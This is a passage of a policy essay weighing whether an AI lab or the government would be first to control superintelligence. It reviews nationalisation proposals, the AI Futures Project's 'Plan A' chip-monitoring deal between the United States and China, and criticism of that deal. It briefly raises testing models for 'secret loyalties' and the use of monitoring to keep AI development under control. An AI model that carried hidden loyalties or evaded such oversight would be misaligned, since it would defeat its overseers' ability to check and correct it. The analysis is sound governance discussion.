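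The pay rule could drive away the specialists whom a new owner would need most during a takeoff. The proposal would also apply only once the companies fail financially, whereas a lab close to superintelligence would probably be attracting more money than ever. It therefore suits a world where AI progress disappoints investors better than one where a lab might secure the outcome.

The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take over the labs now and pay their owners nothing. He sees the dispute as a matter of sovereignty, in which the people have to prevail over a few very rich men who control a dangerous weapon, and he would use the Defense Production Act to do it. He wants to avoid repeating France's nationalisations of the 1980s, which paid shareholders heavily. But the American constitution requires just compensation when the government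 takes private property, so it would be hard to avoid paying the owners. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property has also lapsed, so an outright seizure would probably need a new law.

Adam Thierer opposes all of this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He also objects to partial ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in large AI companies and reported talks about federal stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, markets show which ideas work by letting many firms try and fail, whereas partial government ownership would require officials to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

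That is a good argument for an industry in which one firm's mistake lets another do better, but it is weaker if the first firm to succeed can stop the others from trying. Competition would have time to expose bad products and bad management in a five-year takeoff, but a four-month takeoff might end before anyone could act on what competition exposed. Thierer's warning about officials choosing favourites applies however fast the takeoff is, and an emergency would make favouritism easier to disguise.

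Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers whether to merge democratic countries' AGI efforts. It concludes that the answer is very unclear, but its best guess is that merging them would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* applies the same concern to any single project that reaches AGI first, whoever runs it, but acknowledges that high safety standards may be harder to maintain across many separate projects.

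### A slowdown that leaves nobody in charge

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, a plan meant to keep either a lab or a government from gaining overwhelming power. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and by locating large data centres, which are hard to hide. Then they move the chips to licensed sites where each side can audit what the other is running. The project estimates that they would find 98.5% of all chips, and that a country cheating with the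 remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, keep it in secure data centres, and use it to work out how to make smarter AI safe. Private companies keep training and selling the models throughout. They have to publish their research, "everything but the model weights", as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026).

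No lab could secure the outcome alone under such a deal, because it couldn't exceed the ceiling or hide a lead. A government couldn't easily do so either, because foreign auditors would be in its data centres. Legislatures would also have time to pass several laws, even if each took three years.

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier thinks Plan A would give the state too much power. He objects to monitoring devices on data centre networks and to the option of shutting down 90% of training computers, and says the plan barely considers how officials could abuse them. He notes that states have committed more of history's horrors than companies have. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already inspect data centres, commandeer a company through the Defense Production Act, or cut off its revenue with export controls. It says the monitoring would let the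 public and foreign governments see what the American government can already see, and it denies that the plan nationalises anything.

The government cut off two products in a day with the June order, which confirms part of this answer. But a president who wants to monitor a data centre today has to find a legal basis and may face a lawsuit, while under Plan A the monitoring equipment would already be running. Foreign auditors would make it harder to misuse that equipment secretly, but they would help less if both governments wanted to misuse it. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan concedes that the two countries could drift into a more authoritarian version, and replies that the other plans have the same weakness.

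Others doubt that the politics would work. A reader of the project's announcement asks why a government that had decided AI companies were too powerful wouldn't take them over. The project gives a better answer about China, which is behind and so would gain from an enforced tie. Another weakness came up in AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan. If someone found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, counting chips would no longer reveal who was doing it. The plan is meant to slow such research but doesn't stop researchers from sharing ideas.

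The blogger thezvi doesn't endorse Plan A but wants people to take it seriously, and collects many other reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks the attempt could convince leaders to shut AI development down entirely. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the premise of near-omnipotent AI implausible. If he is right, no lab could secure the outcome, and a slowdown is unnecessary.

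In the scenario, a new American administration adopts the plan in 2029, only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Alexander says the monitoring technology needs one to two years of work, so someone would have to start building it by 2028, before politicians had agreed to use it. The METR employee quoted earlier expects a more modest version of the plan, in which outside auditors see the research but the public doesn't, because full transparency would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets.

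### Preparing without knowing who will be first

If people wrongly expect the lab to win, they will have spent years trying to improve one company's judgment while neglecting the officials who end up in charge. The government will then step in without agreed terms or good information, and it may halt a careful lab while a less careful rival continues. The lab may also have cut its safety checks to try to win a race it had no chance of winning.

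If people expect the government to win but the lab finishes first, nobody will have written down what the lab is allowed to do with its power, because everyone assumed Washington would decide. The lab may have no plan beyond building the AI.

The first mistake is more likely to matter if the earlier comparison is roughly right, since an informed government willing to act was faster in every row. The second is usually harder to repair, because nobody could reverse a secured outcome that turned out badly, whereas the government lifted its June order after 18 days. But the first mistake can also become permanent if officials take over the AI and use it themselves.

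A simple rule shows how likelihood and damage trade off. Let p be the chance that the lab is faster, A the harm if that happens and nobody has prepared for it, and B the harm of being equally unprepared for the government. Preparing for the lab should come first if

p × A > (1 − p) × B

If p is 10%, A has to be more than nine times as bad as B. For a lab that hides a seven-month sprint from everyone but its thousand employees, p was 67%, so A needs to be only about half as bad as B. A person who thinks either outcome could be permanent has little reason to consider A much worse than B, and should mostly follow the probabilities.

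Many preparations don't require choosing between the answers. Monthly reports on automated research help the government notice developments sooner and give a lab the record it needs to ask for permission to continue. Independent tests for secret loyalties would help protect the state from a lab and the public from the state. So would a rule that nobody, including a chief executive or president, can redirect the most capable models alone, with logs that a court or legislative committee can read. Monitoring equipment for data centres could verify a domestic halt next year and a treaty with China later. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Plan A whom thezvi quotes, thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if the rest of the plan were carried out badly.

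Other steps make sense only if one answer is right. Moving a lab's computers abroad helps only if the lab deserves more trust than its government, and merging the leading labs into a national project helps only if the reverse is true. Both would be hard to undo. Forethought prefers measures that are good whether there is one project or several. A government that halts a lab for 90 days can still decide afterward whether to take it over.
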